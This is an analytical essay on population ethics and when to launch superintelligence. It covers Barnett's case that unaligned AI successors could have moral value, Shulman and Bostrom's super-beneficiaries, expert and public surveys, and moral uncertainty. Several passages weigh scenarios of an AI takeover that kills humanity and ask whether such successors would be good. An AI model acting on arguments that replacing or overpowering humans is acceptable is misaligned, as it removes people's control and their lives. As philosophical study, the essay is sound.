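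Barnett defended this more fully in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved at least twice, it is probably not a rare accident. Barnett also says that an AI with a silly goal could still enjoy pursuing it. He can imagine a civilisation of conscious paperclip makers who take satisfaction in every paperclip, and he sees no more moral worth in a person's desire for a luxury watch than in their desire for paperclips.

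The octopus is good evidence that very different brains can be conscious, but weaker evidence about software, because natural selection shaped both octopuses and humans to survive in a body. Barnett's better argument is that the AIs in a human-controlled future might not be conscious either. In both futures, he expects AIs to be conscious mainly if conscious ones are cheaper or more useful. General doubt about machine consciousness then lowers the value of both futures, but it affects the human-controlled one less because that future also contains humans.

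Another reply is that the successors might not pursue anything of value. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano compared them to companies rather than children, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising its equivalent of profit. Barnett answers that developers will train AIs largely on human writing, so even AIs that don't share our preferences will probably absorb many of our ideas about what matters. He also doubts that humans would do much better, because few people are total utilitarians and most of the conscious creatures that people deliberately create are farm animals.

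One commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replied that other humans who reflect on their values may reach conclusions similar to the commenter's own, and that some of the richest people already devote much of their wealth to what they call altruism. This argument doesn't require most humans to be altruists, because if even 1% of resources went to creating excellent lives as efficiently as possible, that 1% might account for most of the value in the future. A few altruistic AIs could do the same, but we know that some humans want to, and nobody knows what the AIs that defeated us would want.

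Barnett also objects to delaying AI on grounds that apply even if AIs have no moral value. He argues that if AIs will eventually take control whatever we do, a delay gives us a few more years of human rule and changes nothing afterwards. Supporters of delay have to show that it would put the world on a permanently better path, and he thinks we would never believe that a housing policy could do that.

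MacAskill's essay explains why superintelligence could be different from housing. A government could write a constitution, give advanced AIs the goal of enforcing it, and store copies of the AIs in many places. It could periodically reload the original version to check that later ones hadn't drifted. Rulers who never died, or who designed the next generation to agree with them, could also preserve their values. If the first superintelligence has this much lasting influence, a delay that gives it better goals could matter for as long as civilisation lasts, but one that only postpones the same superintelligence could not.

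### Digital minds that need less than we do

The AI civilisation considered so far is at best roughly as good as ours. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that it would eventually be possible to create "super-beneficiaries", minds that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. The philosopher Robert Nozick had earlier used the term "utility monster" for a being that gains so much from our sacrifices that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it.

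There are many ways to make a digital mind that gets more well-being than a human from the same resources. Running it might cost less than feeding and housing a human, and it might run so fast that it lived through thousands of years in one. Designers could leave out boredom and the other mechanisms that limit our pleasures. Our worst pains may also be more intense than our best pleasures, because an animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal gains it nearly as much. Designers could correct that imbalance. If well-being consists in getting what you want, the task is even easier, because someone could build a mind whose only desire, that there be at least fourteen stars, is already satisfied.

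Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy one human needs for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life. The energy that supports eight billion people would then support 960 billion digital minds. If they were as happy as we are, replacing humanity would multiply total well-being by 120, and a world reserved for humans would achieve less than 1% of what was possible. On the total view, failing to create these minds would be an existential catastrophe. Once they existed, a simple utilitarian would have to give them everything and let humanity die out, unless we were still useful to them.

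On the average view, 120 times as many equally happy lives would be no improvement, but happier lives would be. Somebody who is neutral about creating happy people has no reason to create super-beneficiaries, and may have a reason not to, since their claims could harm us. But once digital minds exist, a person-affecting evaluator who accepts that they matter would have to count them too.

This problem also arises for people who aren't utilitarians. Suppose a fixed budget gives every human a basic income just large enough to live on. If a hundred digital minds for every human then claim an equal share, each payment falls to about 1% of its former size. That is too little for a human to live on, though it is enough for a digital mind that needs 1/120 as much.

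Shulman and Bostrom propose that humans and super-beneficiaries share resources. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They think the last option could be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. The table combines this estimate with the ratio of 120 to 1.

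| Division of resources | Value on the total view | Value to humans |
|---|---|---|
| All to humans | 1 | 100% |
| All to super-beneficiaries | 120 | 0% |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | 119.99 | At least 90% |
| A coin toss between the first two | 60.5 | 50% |

Both sides should therefore prefer sharing to a fight that either might win. But the 90% figure depends on how quickly additional resources become less valuable to people. If resources grow a millionfold, 0.01% of them is a hundred times what humanity has today. If having x times today's resources is worth 1 − 1/x, this share is worth 99% as much as having everything. If every tenfold increase is equally valuable, the share is worth only a third as much as having everything, because humans get two of the six possible tenfold increases.

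It may also be hard to make the agreement last. Digital minds would vastly outnumber us, and a total utilitarian among them would see that our 0.01% could support far more of them than of us. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the agreement. They admit that designing someone to consent may be objectionable, but reply that programmers have to give an AI some preferences, whereas parents can leave their children's to nature. They would also consider limits on copying. If humans could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, we would surely restrict how many each person could have. If we could duplicate ourselves, we might have to share one vote with our copies.

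The compromise greatly weakens any argument for letting AIs replace us, since 99.99% of the value is available without killing anyone. But humans who remained in control might not give away so much. If they kept 90%, the world would have a value of 12.9 on the scale in the table, about 11% of the maximum. On the total view, a takeover by AIs who filled the world with happy minds would be about nine times as good, so keeping humans in control is not enough to secure most of what a total utilitarian wants.

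### What experts expect

The argument depends on whether digital minds are possible and how well their lives would go. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) put these questions to 67 people in February and March 2025. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about those with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a human's.

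The median participant thought there was a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will ever create one. The median estimate was a 20% chance of this happening by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Participants thought simulated brains were more likely than machine learning systems to be capable of experience (88% versus 70%), but expected machine learning to produce the first digital mind.

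For some later questions, Caviola and Saad asked participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine learning system created by 2040:

- How quickly would their numbers matter? The median forecast was that digital minds could together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years.
- Would their lives be good? On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median rating for their collective welfare after ten years was 5 and the mean was 4.4. A fifth of those who answered expected it to be negative, for reasons such as painful training, monotonous work and a lack of legal protection.
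- How much of their welfare would belong to minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity? The median answer was 7.5%, and the most common answer was zero.

The last answer is less of a problem for Shulman and Bostrom than it seems. Their 120 to 1 ratio requires only that digital minds be cheap, not that any single mind be capable of more welfare than a human. The question also covers only the first ten years.

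The sample is the main reason for caution. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that people who think digital minds are likely or important were probably more willing to take part. The median estimate of the chance of digital minds by 2040 was about 50% among researchers who study them and 15% among the forecasters, of whom there were only seven. They also didn't ask how likely AIs would be to have good lives after a takeover, which we need to know to estimate *a*. Still, the answers suggest that we shouldn't set *a* at zero merely because the successors would be machines.

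Participants also disagreed about whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad, though overall they leaned slightly towards good. Some wanted time to prepare, while others feared that a moratorium would delay the first digital minds until more was at stake.

### Survival or quality

If humans could keep control and still waste most of the future, perhaps we should worry less about surviving and more about what happens afterwards. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue for giving both similar priority in *Better Futures*, a series of essays that the research organisation Forethought published in August 2025. Their basic model multiplies S, the probability that we avoid a future of almost no value, by F, the expected value of the future if we do, as a fraction of the best we could feasibly achieve.

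In the example from Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), S is 80% and F is 10%, so the expected value is 8% of the best feasible future. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of two points. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the risk, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would add as much expected value as guaranteeing survival.

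This can change which launch is better. Suppose a delay would lower launch risk from 20% to 10% but let a worse government launch first, reducing F from 10% to 8%. The expected value would fall from 8% to 7.2%, even though humanity would be more likely to survive. The delay would be worthwhile only if F stayed above about 8.9%.

The model can also count a takeover by Barnett's successors as survival. It treats a takeover as a failure to survive only if the value of the resulting future is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. An AI civilisation worth 5% of the best feasible future would count as survival with a poor result, and would be half as good as the human future in the example.

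Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) gives reasons to expect F to be so low. It describes a "common-sense utopia" where a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace, then lists ways in which it might still fall far short. This utopia might be tiny compared with a settled galaxy. In similarly rich futures, people might own digital beings and badly mistreat them, or give them so many votes that human values disappeared. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a single mistake of this kind could lose most of the future's value.

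The low figure has a consequence that many people would find reckless. The essay measures value by gambles, so if the common-sense utopia is worth less than 60% of the best future, we should prefer a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse adds that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be barren. It might be our own world without its harm and pain. But anyone who would refuse the gamble doesn't believe the best future is that much better, so for them F is higher and survival matters more.

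In a reply to readers of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill noted that if F is 10%, there is more room to improve quality than survival as long as existential risk this century is below 90%, though the argument weakens as the risk rises. At a risk of 50%, solving the problem of quality is worth 9 times as much as solving the problem of survival, rather than 36 times.

MacAskill considers tractability the best objection, meaning that we may not know how to make the distant future better. A developer can fund safety research on its own, but fair treatment of digital minds or a sensible division of outer space would probably need laws and treaties.

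On the other hand, the worlds we save may be worse than average. In Forethought's example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. If we prevent a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run. The future we have saved is worth only 1.9% on average, about a fifth of the 10% we would get by weighting the two worlds equally. Reducing the risk is still good in both worlds.

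### When a larger future is worse

All of this assumes that F is positive. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises one of the models in *No Easy Eutopia* for multiplying factors between zero and one, since we could easily produce a future of negative value. Suppose that if we survive, there is a 90% chance of a future worth 10% of the best one and a 10% chance of a future as bad as the best one would be good. The expected value is 0.9 × 10% − 0.1 × 100% = −1%, so survival would make things slightly worse in expectation, even if suffering and happiness count equally.

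Suffering-focused views give suffering more weight than happiness. Imagine a future of 10¹⁶ lives in which 99% are happy and 1% are as miserable as the others are happy. If suffering counts the same as happiness, this future is very good. If suffering counts a hundred times as much, the 10¹⁴ miserable lives narrowly outweigh the happy ones, and a future ten times larger is ten times worse. If no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, even one life of such suffering in a billion is enough to make the future bad. Forethought notes that some suffering-focused views would therefore treat any widespread settlement of other stars as a moral catastrophe, however people divided up the resources.

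Digital minds raise the stakes because if happy minds take few resources to run, miserable ones could too. If one person's energy could run 120 digital minds, the energy for a city of a million people could run 120 million minds in torment. Shulman and Bostrom therefore want any compromise to include measures against such efficient production of misery, even if humans have to give something up. They also mention asymmetric views on which we needn't fill the future with happiness for its own sake but must keep the overall balance of happiness and suffering above zero. Someone with such a view might want many happy super-beneficiaries to offset suffering elsewhere, but someone who denies that happiness can offset suffering would see no point in creating them.

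If Barnett is right about what follows an AI takeover, the future would still be large and AIs could cause as much suffering as humans could, so someone who puts suffering first shouldn't assume that a launch that kills everyone would be good. Suppose a future under human control has a 5% chance of containing vast suffering and a future under AI control has a 10% chance. A delay that lowers the risk of takeover from 50% to 5% then lowers the chance of vast suffering from 7.5% to 5.25%. If the two chances are swapped, the same delay raises it from 7.5% to 9.75%. So a person who cares only about preventing suffering can't choose a launch date by asking whether humanity would survive, and has to judge whether vast suffering is more likely under humans or their AI successors.

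## Checking the weighting against what living people and governments care about

Kulveit was among the readers who objected, when Bostrom posted his 2026 paper on the online forum LessWrong, that people want things for the world as well as for themselves. A woman who wants humanity to survive loses more in a failed launch than her own remaining years, so a calculation that omits this wish gets her interests wrong. Haggstrom makes the same objection. Bostrom discusses people's concern for others, but only for others alive now, which leaves out Haggstrom's own concern for future generations.

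Bostrom answered that real decisions usually rest on an even narrower basis than his. Voters and governments give little weight to people who might be conceived thousands of years from now, and not much to living foreigners. One critic replied that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. The critic also thought nearly any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive lived happily until they died. Bostrom agreed that governments follow no consistent moral view, but thought they act more as if they served current citizens than as if they served all possible people equally. They spend much more on amenities for the living than on nuclear waste or the climate, and they leave large debts to later generations.

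The debts are weak evidence, because later generations also inherit the bonds and whatever the borrowing paid for. Apart from that, both sides could be right. Someone who cares only a little about the future could regret universal infertility, but would have to care much more to treat possible people as equals. The critic doubted that anyone treats possible people as equals, and objected only to the assumption that people are indifferent to extinction.

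None of this settles what is right. Governments ignored the interests of slaves for centuries, which was no evidence that those interests didn't matter. Bostrom also pointed out that his earlier, impersonal papers, which the critic liked, are even further from how governments behave. But what people value still matters for a launch date. If getting what we want is part of our interests, our wishes about humanity's future belong in the person-affecting calculation. Even somebody who thinks only experiences matter should want to know what the public would accept before choosing a date for everyone.

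### Whether people find extinction uniquely bad

Another participant in the discussion argued that people care only weakly about humanity's future, and cited a set of experiments. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) used a version of Parfit's three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. It asked subjects who ranked the outcomes in this order, from best to worst, whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. Those who chose the last two counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

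Each participant saw one of five versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct. In a fourth, any survivors would recover and live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness. The table shows what percentage found extinction uniquely bad.

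| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People whose top cause is existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think first of the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. One short reminder roughly doubled the percentage, so the first answers can't be very settled. Describing a wonderful future had an even greater effect, but in that version humanity is certain to recover from the smaller catastrophe, while in the reminder version recovery is only possible. Some of the increase may therefore come from the certainty of recovery rather than the quality of the future.

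The basic result doesn't show that most people care little about humanity's future. With eight billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. To find the second difference greater, you would have to think losing the future is at least as bad as another 4.8 billion deaths. Someone who thought it was as bad as four billion deaths would still give the majority answer, as would someone who didn't care about it at all.

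This gap matters for when to launch, but it isn't large enough to produce Bostrom's impersonal results. If only deaths count, as in Barnett's calculation, lowering extinction risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about 1.3 years. If losing the future is as bad as 4.8 billion more deaths, the same reduction is equivalent to preventing 128 million deaths and justifies a delay of about two years. On the total view, it could justify a delay of ten million years.

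More recent surveys suggest that people's priorities don't depend much on this kind of arithmetic. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies from the United States and China. In each of the three studies that included the question, between 66% and 70% of people said human extinction within a century would be bad. In one US sample of 185 people, 63% agreed that reducing this risk should be society's very highest priority. But when 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

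The average rank for extinction was 5.3, but people disagreed a lot. The standard deviation was 2.7, which is larger than it would be if people had given extinction every rank from first to eighth equally often. Many people must therefore have ranked it near the top and many others near the bottom.

The median American in these surveys put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% to be the top priority. Coleman and colleagues tried to change this in two experiments. In the first, they asked some participants how likely the destruction of a city of a million people would have to be to become the top priority. Those people then set a much lower threshold for extinction (a median of 9.5% instead of 20%), but gave it no higher priority relative to issues such as education and health care. In the second, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying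 probabilities by stakes changed neither the threshold nor the priorities. People may doubt that anyone can do much about extinction, or they may not set priorities by multiplying.

We also shouldn't take people's stated amounts too literally. The median participant thought the world should spend 11% of its income on preventing extinction. The world spends roughly that much on all health care, which people in the other sample ranked far above preventing extinction.

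### Whether people think it is good to add happy lives

Somebody could want humanity to survive and still agree with Narveson that we should be neutral about making happy people. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tested whether people are neutral in this way. They asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad, and to judge how adding one person would change it. On a scale where 1 meant much worse, 4 equally good and 7 much better, the average was 5.1 for adding an extremely happy person, 4.2 for a person with a neutral life and 3.1 for an extremely unhappy person.

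A second experiment had 369 participants and varied how many people already existed.

| World before the addition | Adding a happy person | Adding an unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Ten billion people with neutral lives | 4.7 | 3.1 |

On average, people thought adding a happy person was about as good as adding an unhappy one was bad. This contradicts both Narveson's neutrality and the procreation asymmetry. The economist Dean Spears got a similar result by asking about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of people thought the child's possible happiness and possible suffering were both morally relevant, while 15% thought only the suffering was.

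These results have had a mixed reception. Reinstein, in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, summarises two expert reviews. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, has only weak confidence in the result because he expects people's answers to depend on which other populations they could choose. The other, an anonymous economist, points out that an average of conflicting opinions may be nobody's opinion. In another of the experiments, only 35% of participants correctly calculated the total happiness of two happy populations, which makes their preferences between populations hard to interpret.

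Nobody in these experiments had to give anything up, which is the larger problem for a launch decision. Someone can think that another happy life makes the world slightly better, yet refuse to give up a year of their own life for it. The scores show that many people reject strict neutrality, but they don't measure how much weight people would give possible lives against existing ones.

Caviola and colleagues also found that people wanted more happiness than suffering before they would call a population good. Even when told that the happiness and suffering were equally intense, people required an average of about 62% of the population to be happy, though the most common answer was 51%. Bruers suspects that the question's wording explains the extra margin. People may leave room for doubt when asked what would make a world good overall, and they might leave just as much if asked what would make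 it bad. If the 62% is a genuine moral judgement, a future in which 60% of people were happy would be worse than no future at all, and the more people it contained, the worse it would be.

### What people would risk for a longer life

Haggstrom offered no data for his guess that most people would refuse Bostrom's gamble even at a 1% risk. The closest polls asked about the benefit and the danger separately. According to *My hobby running deranged surveys*, an online account of informal US polls, 66% of people would choose to live forever in perfect health if they could change their minds later, and 14% would not. Only 6% thought building superintelligence was a good idea, while 75% thought it was a bad one.

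We can't combine these answers into a maximum acceptable risk. Many people who wanted to live forever may not have believed that superintelligence would make it possible. In mid-2025 only 25% of those polled thought superhuman AI would ever exist, and about half a year later 35% did. Still, the 66% suggests that Bostrom is right to count very long lives as a benefit, and the 75% suggests that most people don't want to get them this way.

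The benefit also seems smaller when people think about society. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey about treatments that would let the average person live to at least 120, 51% of Americans thought the treatments would be bad for society and 41% thought they would be good. Health may also matter more to people than length of life. National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* found that 61% would stop their biological age at a particular year, but 64% would accept a shorter life if it were free of physical and mental decline. A successful launch might provide both health and a longer life, so this preference isn't an argument against it.

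*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports a small British survey in which 69% of 198 people preferred a world of two million people who live for 100 years to one of 64 million who live for 75. The larger population has 24 times as many years of life in total, so this is a strong preference for length over numbers. The preference weakened once lives reached about 150 years, and only 52% chose the smaller population when its members would live for 200. If people feel the same about existing lives, they would value the first extra decades highly, but not most of the 1,400 years in Bostrom's calculation.

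### Scheffler's reasons to care about future generations

Among the reasons that extinction would be bad, participants in Coleman and colleagues' research most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Progress and duty don't fit easily into a sum of well-being. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has a theory that explains them better, which he presented in lectures at Oxford in 2015 and in his book *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018). He thinks that population ethics both underestimates and misrepresents our concern for later generations, and that we have at least four kinds of reason to care about them:

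- *Love.* We love humanity and would grieve if it came to an end.
- *Interest.* Much of what we do is valuable to us partly because we expect others to come after us. A researcher looking for a cure that will take fifty years would see little point in it if everyone became infertile tomorrow.
- *Value.* To value music, science or a tradition is partly to want people to keep it going.
- *Reciprocity.* Future people depend on us for their existence and their living conditions, but we also depend on them, since many of our activities would lose their point without them.

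These reasons all start from things we already value. None of them requires us to add up possible lives, or to show that anyone benefits from being born. Scheffler calls this a conservative disposition, though not in a political sense, and compares it to G. A. Cohen's defence of existing value. Suppose we could either add something worth 5 units without destroying anything, or add something worth 10 by destroying something worth 5. A utilitarian is indifferent, because both choices produce a net gain of 5 units, but Cohen would regret the destruction. Scheffler thinks we can value something in this full sense only if we are acquainted with it, so we can't be attached to people who don't exist yet, though we can be attached to humanity and want it to continue.

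Hilary Greaves objects that Scheffler only describes what we already care about, not whether we should care about it. She also finds it grotesque to protect quadrillions of possible people mainly because doing so makes our own lives feel more worthwhile. The first objection is stronger, because most of Scheffler's reasons would disappear if a generation stopped loving humanity and lived only for the moment, while an impersonal evaluator could still say it was wrong to let humanity die out. The second applies mainly to reasons of interest, since someone who wants music to survive is thinking about music, not about how pleasant it is to want this.

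For a launch, the main difference from the total view is that Scheffler's reasons don't keep growing with the size of the future. You can want humanity to continue without caring a trillion times more if it fills a galaxy. We can represent such a concern by adding a fixed value for humanity's survival to Bostrom's formula. In the example where launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, suppose the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year:

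| How much an existing person values humanity's survival | Best wait | Launch risk at that date |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 9.4 years | 19% |
| As much as 1,400 years of their own life | 16 years | 9% |
| As much as 14,000 years of their own life | 31 years | 2% |
| Above everything else | 38 years | 0.9% |

So a person can reach nearly the same date as Bostrom's impersonal evaluator without counting any possible lives, but only if they care about humanity very much. We can't tell from the surveys how many people do.

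Scheffler's reasons also give a different answer from total utilitarianism about AI successors. If AIs killed us and filled the universe with happy minds, a total utilitarian might be satisfied, but somebody who loved humanity would not be. That person might still take some comfort if the AIs kept our music and science alive.

### Laws, declarations and discount rates

Several governments have made formal commitments to future generations. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies such as councils and health boards to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. It also created a commissioner who can review these bodies' work and make recommendations, which they must respond to publicly but can decline to follow. In 2019, the Welsh government cancelled a motorway that the commissioner had opposed, although the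 First Minister also cited its cost.

United Nations member states adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, as an annex to the Pact for the Future. It defines future generations as those that do not yet exist and will inherit the planet, so it assumes that such people will exist. The Welsh Act likewise protects the needs of people who are going to live. Both texts fit Parfit's view that we should care how well later people live, whoever they turn out to be, but someone who is neutral about whether later people exist at all could also accept both.

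Official discount rates seem to support Bostrom's description of governments more strongly. In early 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to drop a 2% annual rate introduced in 2023 and return to guidance from 2003, which uses rates of 3% and 7%. The schedule the British Treasury adopted in 2003 starts at 3.5% and falls in steps to 1% after 300 years. The table shows what a future benefit of $1,000 is worth today under each rule.

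| Rule | In 30 years | In 100 years | In 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 7% | $131 | $1.15 | Practically nothing |
| United States, 3% | $412 | $52 | Less than a tenth of a cent |
| Britain, 3.5% falling to 1% | $356 | $51 | $0.19 |
| Britain's pure time preference alone, 0.5% | $861 | $607 | $83 |

The last row shows why we can't treat these rates as a measure of how much governments care about future people. Of Britain's initial 3.5%, 2 points are there because officials expect people to be richer and so to gain less from extra money. Another point covers the risk of catastrophes and other upheavals that would wipe out the benefits. Only half a point reflects a preference for having benefits sooner. The American rates are based mainly on what savers and investors earn, not on anyone's view of what we owe our descendants. (The US guidance also lets agencies try a lower rate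 when a policy affects later generations.)

An official analysis of extinction that ignored descendants, as analyses of safer roads do, would leave out everyone who would never be born. Whatever the rate, this omission would be larger than the rate's effect.

### The case for prevention from present lives alone

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if they use standard cost-benefit analysis. Their essay *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) starts from a political problem with longtermism, which seems to imply that governments should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from living people. Voters would not accept this. Standard cost-benefit analysis doesn't imply it, because it limits spending to what citizens would pay for their own safety.

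That limit is still very high. Suppose a programme would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 340 million Americans by a tenth of a percentage point over the next decade. It would save 340,000 American lives in expectation. US agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the programme would be worth over $3.4 trillion. Discounting hardly matters over such a short period. Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on this method would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. They would also let governments spend a modest amount on projects that mainly help future generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, since many citizens would be willing to pay something for such projects.

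The weakest part of the argument is the estimate of how much risk the money would remove, which nobody can measure well. But if Shulman and Thornley are even roughly right, a government that served its current citizens well would already spend far more on preventing catastrophes, so Bostrom can't infer much from how governments behave. They may spend too little because election cycles are short or because they hope other countries will pay, not because they are indifferent to people who haven't been born.

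The argument supports making a launch safer much more strongly than delaying it. Safety research uses money that could be spent elsewhere, while a delay could lose lives that superintelligence might save. Lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves eight million people worldwide in expectation, about as many as now die every seven weeks. If all these deaths count equally and successful superintelligence would prevent deaths from current causes, that reduction justifies spending trillions of dollars but waiting only seven weeks.

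## Choosing when unsure which perspective is right

People who work through these arguments often end up unsure whether possible people count. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that only existing people count and a 10% chance that the total view is correct. Philosophers call these probabilities credences, and they call the situation moral uncertainty because the person is unsure which moral theory is right, not what the facts are. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, report that most authors think such a person should consider every theory they find plausible, not just the likeliest one. It is difficult to work out how to combine the theories.

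We can try each method on the launch example from earlier sections, where launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year. The best wait on the person-affecting perspective is 9.4 years, which gives existing people a life expectancy of 910 years and humanity an 81% chance of survival. The best wait on the total view is 38 years, which lowers existing people's life expectancy to 560 years and raises humanity's chance of survival to 95%. We assume that eight billion people are alive now and that survival would lead to 10¹⁶ future lives of a century each.

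The later launch deprives existing people of about 350 years of life each, or 2.8 trillion years altogether. It also adds about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ future lives in expectation.

### Maximising expected moral value

The best-known method treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, such as tomorrow's weather. For each option, we multiply its value under each moral theory by our credence in that theory and add up the results. We then choose the option with the highest total.

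Both theories count the years that existing people would lose, so those 2.8 × 10¹² years get full weight. Only the total view counts the 1.5 × 10¹⁷ years of future lives, so we multiply them by the person's 10% credence in that view. The result is 1.5 × 10¹⁶ years, more than 5,000 times the loss. The person should therefore choose the later launch, despite being 90% sure that it takes centuries of expected life from everyone for nothing. A credence of 1 in 50,000 in the total view would be enough for the same result. If the person can choose any date, the best one is only about four days earlier than the date that gives humanity the best chance of survival.

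Greaves and Ord (2017) show in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* that this happens quite generally. They consider an action that makes present people slightly better off but raises the risk of extinction. As the possible future population grows, the total view opposes the action more and more strongly, without limit. Person-affecting views favour it only by the benefit to present people, which stays the same size. Average and variable-value views may also favour it, but only by a limited amount. So for any credence in the total view above zero, the total view determines the choice if the possible future population is large enough. Greaves and Ord call this overpowering.

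To test whether the real future is large enough, they also assume that humanity can expect another million years with seven billion people per century, or 7 × 10¹³ lives. If present people give up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, the sacrifice is equivalent to 7 million lives and the expected gain is 700 million. On the total view, which counts both, caution has a net expected gain of 693 million lives. This is 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view, so a credence of about 1% in the total view is enough to favour caution.

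For our launch, we can keep the credence at 10% and vary the size of the future.

| Future lives if humanity survives | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁰ (if birth rates stay low) | 9.6 years |
| 10¹² | 16 years |
| 10¹⁴ | 37 years |
| 10¹⁶ | 38 years |

Someone who expects only tens of billions of future births can therefore accept this method and still launch almost as early as existing people would prefer.

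The result also has two limits. First, Greaves and Ord leave out theories on which some outcomes are incommensurable, such as critical-range views, because nobody has a good account of how to include them. Second, if the person gives some credence to critical-level views, a blend of theories determines what they should do. With 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with critical level c, they should act as if they had 50% credence in a single view with critical level c/5. This still favours safety if the welfare of future lives is above c/5, but if it is below, a vast future is something to avoid.

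### Whether the theories share a scale

All of this assumes that we can compare amounts of value between theories. Greaves and Ord illustrate the problem with two populations. The first has four people at a well-being level of 50, and the second has sixteen people at 25. The total view values them at 200 and 400, and the average view at 50 and 25. With equal credence in both views, the second population ranks higher, because a gain of 200 outweighs a loss of 25. But we could also write the average view's values as 50 million and 25 million. The average view would be unchanged, since the ratios stay the same, but the first population would now rank far higher.

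Some philosophers conclude that such comparisons are meaningless, which would rule out this method. Others think each person has to settle on some exchange rate between theories, even if no rule determines which rate is correct.

The objection is less serious for our two perspectives than for the total and average views. Our two perspectives both agree that an extra year for an existing person is good and disagree only about who else counts, so it is natural to give that year the same value on both. Someone could still hold that existing people matter more on the person-affecting perspective than on the total view, but they would have to matter about 6,000 times more to reverse the result in our example.

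### Letting the largest stakes decide

Even with a common scale, many people object that this method is fanatical, because a theory gains influence just by assigning higher stakes. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human. Someone who thought this theory almost certainly false might still have to organise their life around it.

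Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who take their result as a reason to reject expected moral value. They agree that a minuscule credence that setting cats on fire for fun is good shouldn't guide anyone. But they think credence in the total view is more like the chance of a house fire, which we insure against even though it is well under 1%. Since every known population axiology has implausible implications, they argue that an honest inquirer should have a credence of at least about 1% in the total view.

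This is a good reply to the charge that the probability is too small, and the worry about tiny probabilities of vast value hardly applies to a credence of 10%, but it doesn't make the method's advice any more stable. Suppose the person moves four points of credence from the person-affecting perspective to a suffering-focused view, on which the same future would be three times as bad as it is good on the total view. The value of survival is then proportional to 10% × 1 − 4% × 3 = −2%. The stakes would still be astronomical, but the method's advice would reverse in favor of the launch more likely to leave the future empty, even though the person would still be 86% sure that only existing people count.

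### Following the most probable theory

The simplest alternative is to act on the theory with the highest credence. In our example, that means launching after 9.4 years. The launch time would be the same if the credences were 51% and 49%, regardless of the size of the future.

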